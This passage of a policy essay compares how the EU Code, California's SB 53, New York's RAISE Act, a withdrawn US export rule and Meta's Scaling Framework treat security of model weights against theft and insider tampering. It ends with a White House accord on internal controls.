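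The law also sets no minimum level of security. A company could comply by describing weak controls and following them, although customers, journalists and regulators could read the description. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company that found a backdoor before anyone was harmed would not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

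The duty to publish a framework falls only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only for models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. This excludes most fully open projects because of their size, whatever they publish. A common approximation for the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights and up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, this gives about 1.1 × 10^24, roughly a ninth of the EU's threshold and a ninetieth of California's. Later training stages add to the total but would not bring it near either threshold.

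Even some large open models could fall below California's threshold. For a model like Muse Spark Open, the formula counts only the weights that are active for each token. With 42 billion active weights, pre-training alone would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly 70 times as many as Ai2 used. Such a model is not necessarily exempt, because reinforcement learning also counts towards the threshold and can take a great deal of computing. Still, a threshold based on computing can miss a widely used model, and wide use makes tampering harmful.

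The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to protect frontier models within their control against unauthorised access or misuse. Copies on other people's computers are outside the developer's control, so the bill would also have treated published weights differently, without an explicit exemption. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

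### The withdrawn US export rule

The US government briefly had a rule that treated published and unpublished model weights differently. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mostly concerned advanced chips but also extended export controls to model weights for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries.

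The export rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The EU's Code, written a few months later, has the same two exemptions. They make sense in an export rule. Its purpose was to keep foreign rivals from getting the strongest models, and a licence requirement cannot deny them something they can download.

The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The rule had given closed developers a legal reason to know who could copy their weights and where the copies went. It gave no one a legal reason to prevent tampering, because an insider who alters a model and leaves it on the company's servers exports nothing.

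### Meta's framework

Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework is a more useful test than any of these laws because Meta publishes some models and keeps others closed. Version 2, from April 2026, replaced a framework from February 2025. Both sort models into three levels of risk and set security measures for each level.

| Risk level | Security in February 2025 | Security in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
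| Critical | Access for a small number of experts; protection against hacking and theft, as far as feasible and commercially practicable | Heightened controls on access to weights, overseen by senior executives; protection against tampering and theft, as far as feasible and commercially practicable |
| High | Access for a core research team; protection against hacking and theft | Heightened controls on access to weights; protection against tampering and theft |
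| Moderate or lower | Depends on the release strategy | Depends on the deployment strategy |

Meta (2025) did not mention tampering in its security measures. The 2026 version mentions it at both upper levels, which is an improvement. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new version as more rigorous.

The later framework is looser in other respects. The earlier one specified roughly who could have access at the upper levels, whereas "heightened access controls" could be stricter than limiting access to a core research team, or much less strict. The earlier framework also called for Meta to stop developing critical models and not to release high-risk ones. Under the later one, Meta continues developing critical models and releases high-risk ones, with safeguards in both cases.

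Meta explains that, at the critical risk level, preventing unauthorised access or misuse would require restricting access to the weights so tightly that active development, which needs a wider team, could not continue. This is the most extreme form of premise 4, the burden of controls. Meta would continue developing such a model only if other safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

For models at the lowest level, the security measures "will depend on the deployment strategy". The argument that publishing weights makes staff access controls unnecessary is strongest for these models. If Meta planned to publish a model that posed no serious risk, it could reasonably decide that keeping the weights secret for a few weeks before release had little value.

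Even then, Meta would have to keep some controls under its framework. The framework's baseline protection against theft and tampering applies to every frontier model released under it, including an "open release", where outsiders receive the weights. No clause ends this protection on publication, so on a literal reading Meta has promised to keep protecting the official copy from tampering.

The baseline applies only to models that Meta releases, and the framework treats a model used only by Meta's staff as an internal deployment. If Meta rated an internal model moderate and never released it, the security measures would depend entirely on the deployment strategy. The framework also covers only "frontier" models, meaning those that were trained with at least 10^26 operations or have unusually dangerous capabilities. Small open models such as Muse Glimmer probably fall outside it, although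 a backdoor in one could reach many laptops.

Under Meta's framework, a modified version of a model generally keeps the original's risk rating. If minor fine-tuning makes a high-risk model more dangerous, the new version needs safeguards at least equivalent to the original's. For Meta, this settles most of what the EU's Code leaves unclear about variants, including those Meta trains for tests.

Meta's way of measuring risk also differs from the EU's exemption. Under its 2025 framework, Meta counted a catastrophic outcome only if nobody could already cause it with "existing tools and resources". In 2026 Meta excluded general-purpose AI from the tools used in that comparison. By this measure, a model that could help build a biological weapon is no less risky after a competitor publishes an equally helpful one. Under the EU's Code, the competitor's release could exempt the model from the security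 commitment. Meta's approach keeps controls in place when they may no longer prevent much harm from theft, but it also prevents another company's decision from removing them.

### How Meta applies the framework

Meta sets security measures according to the risk level it assigns before adding safeguards. The heightened controls should therefore apply to Muse Spark 1.1, whose risk Meta judged to be moderate or lower only after adding safeguards. Muse Wonder is in a similar position because, without safeguards, Meta could not rule out the high risk level for chemical and biological misuse (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Meta promised to publish a full report with further safety evaluations soon.

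The framework commits Meta to include an overview of weight security, covering internal and external threats, in its report on each frontier release. In two of the reports, this overview is only two sentences long. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), on a version of Muse Spark that uses several cooperating agents to reason for longer, describes a "multi-pronged, lifecycle-driven framework" against tampering and theft and refers to the original Muse Spark report for its main elements. The report on Muse Spark 1.1, a month later, has nearly the same two sentences. They show that Meta regards tampering as a risk to its weights, but not how many employees can change the weights or whether a second person has to approve changes.

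Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description would help an attacker. But a company can disclose that two people must approve each release without making the rule easier to evade.

Weight security also matters to these reports because their risk ratings can depend on it. When Meta assessed Muse Spark Contemplating, it did not consider the risk of someone maliciously retraining the model, because people who use a chat service do not have the weights. If an employee leaked them, that assumption would be false and the rating would no longer describe the risk. Meta also allows itself to count protection against unauthorised access when it judges how well a closed model's safeguards work.

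A closed model's safety rating depends partly on controls over staff. An open model's rating already allows for retraining by outsiders, so it should hold without those controls once the weights are published. This supports the argument that publishing the weights makes controls against theft unnecessary. It does not support dropping controls against tampering, since a safety rating is of little use if someone alters the model after the tests.

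The people in charge of the controls are also insiders. Meta's chief AI officer oversees the whole process of evaluation and safeguards, approves deployments, and shares responsibility for the controls on critical models with the director of alignment and risk. Employees can report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, but the reports go to both executives as well as an internal governance office, so a report that one of them had secretly changed a model would reach that executive. Meta's board provides some oversight, and California's law protects certain employees who take serious safety concerns to the state's attorney general.

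### Four cases

Muse Spark 1.2 is an example of a model awaiting publication. Meta took more than two months to publish weights it had promised within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The table shows how each set of rules would treat such a model and three other cases. It assumes that the model is large enough for each rule to apply, except in the row for a fully open laboratory, which describes a laboratory of Ai2's size.

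| Case | EU Code | SB 53 | Withdrawn export rule | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open laboratory | No duty, because of size | No duty, because of size | No control | Probably not a frontier model |
| Model awaiting publication | Protect until upload, unless a better model is public | Describe and follow controls on copying and changes | Licence needed if ahead of open models | Protect against theft and tampering |
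| Closed model weaker than the best open one | Exempt | Same duty as for any other unreleased model | Exempt | Depends on risk, not on open models |
| Insider who alters weights before upload | Not a named risk, though some measures help | Covered if the change is unauthorised | Not covered | Covered |

Most of the rules require a developer to guard a model's weights until it publishes them, and none treats a promise to publish as publication. If an employee had leaked Muse Spark 1.2 in September, she could not have cited Meta's announcement that it planned to publish the model as a defense.

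The rules differ most on closed models that are weaker than a public one. The two that exempt these models are mainly meant to keep capabilities away from outsiders, and the exemption is correct for that purpose. California's law and Meta's framework also cover tampering, and neither contains the exemption. This difference may be unplanned, but it is what one would expect if protection against tampering serves a different purpose from keeping capabilities away from outsiders.

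If the same insider alters the weaker closed model, the EU's Code gives the least protection. The company is exempt from Commitment 6 because a better model is available for download, so it need not follow the appendix, including the background checks and training data checks that would have made his work harder. He could plant a backdoor in a model with hundreds of millions of users, and the company would have broken no security commitment.

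A fully open laboratory is mostly free of these duties today because of its small size. If one trained a model above every threshold and published each checkpoint as soon as it was saved, the EU's security duty would end almost as soon as it began, and California's clause would cover hardly any unreleased weights. Neither law would require the laboratory to control who could change the official copies. Meta's promise of a baseline against tampering comes closer to requiring this, because it does not depend on the weights being secret.

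The EU could fix most of this with a small change to Commitment 6. The duty to protect a model against theft would still end when the company published it or a better model became public, but the duty to protect it against unauthorised changes would last as long as the company distributed the model or ran it for customers. For a published model, this would take little work, because the company would only need to control the upload account, protect the signing key and keep the logs.

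### The White House accord

American companies may soon have a more detailed standard under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.) Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

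"Internal controls" could include permissions, approval of releases, logs and limits on computing jobs. If the standards concern only theft, companies would have good reason to exempt their published models. If they also cover changes to weights, an auditor could check who can alter a model before its release and who has to approve the change, which Meta's two-sentence overviews leave out.
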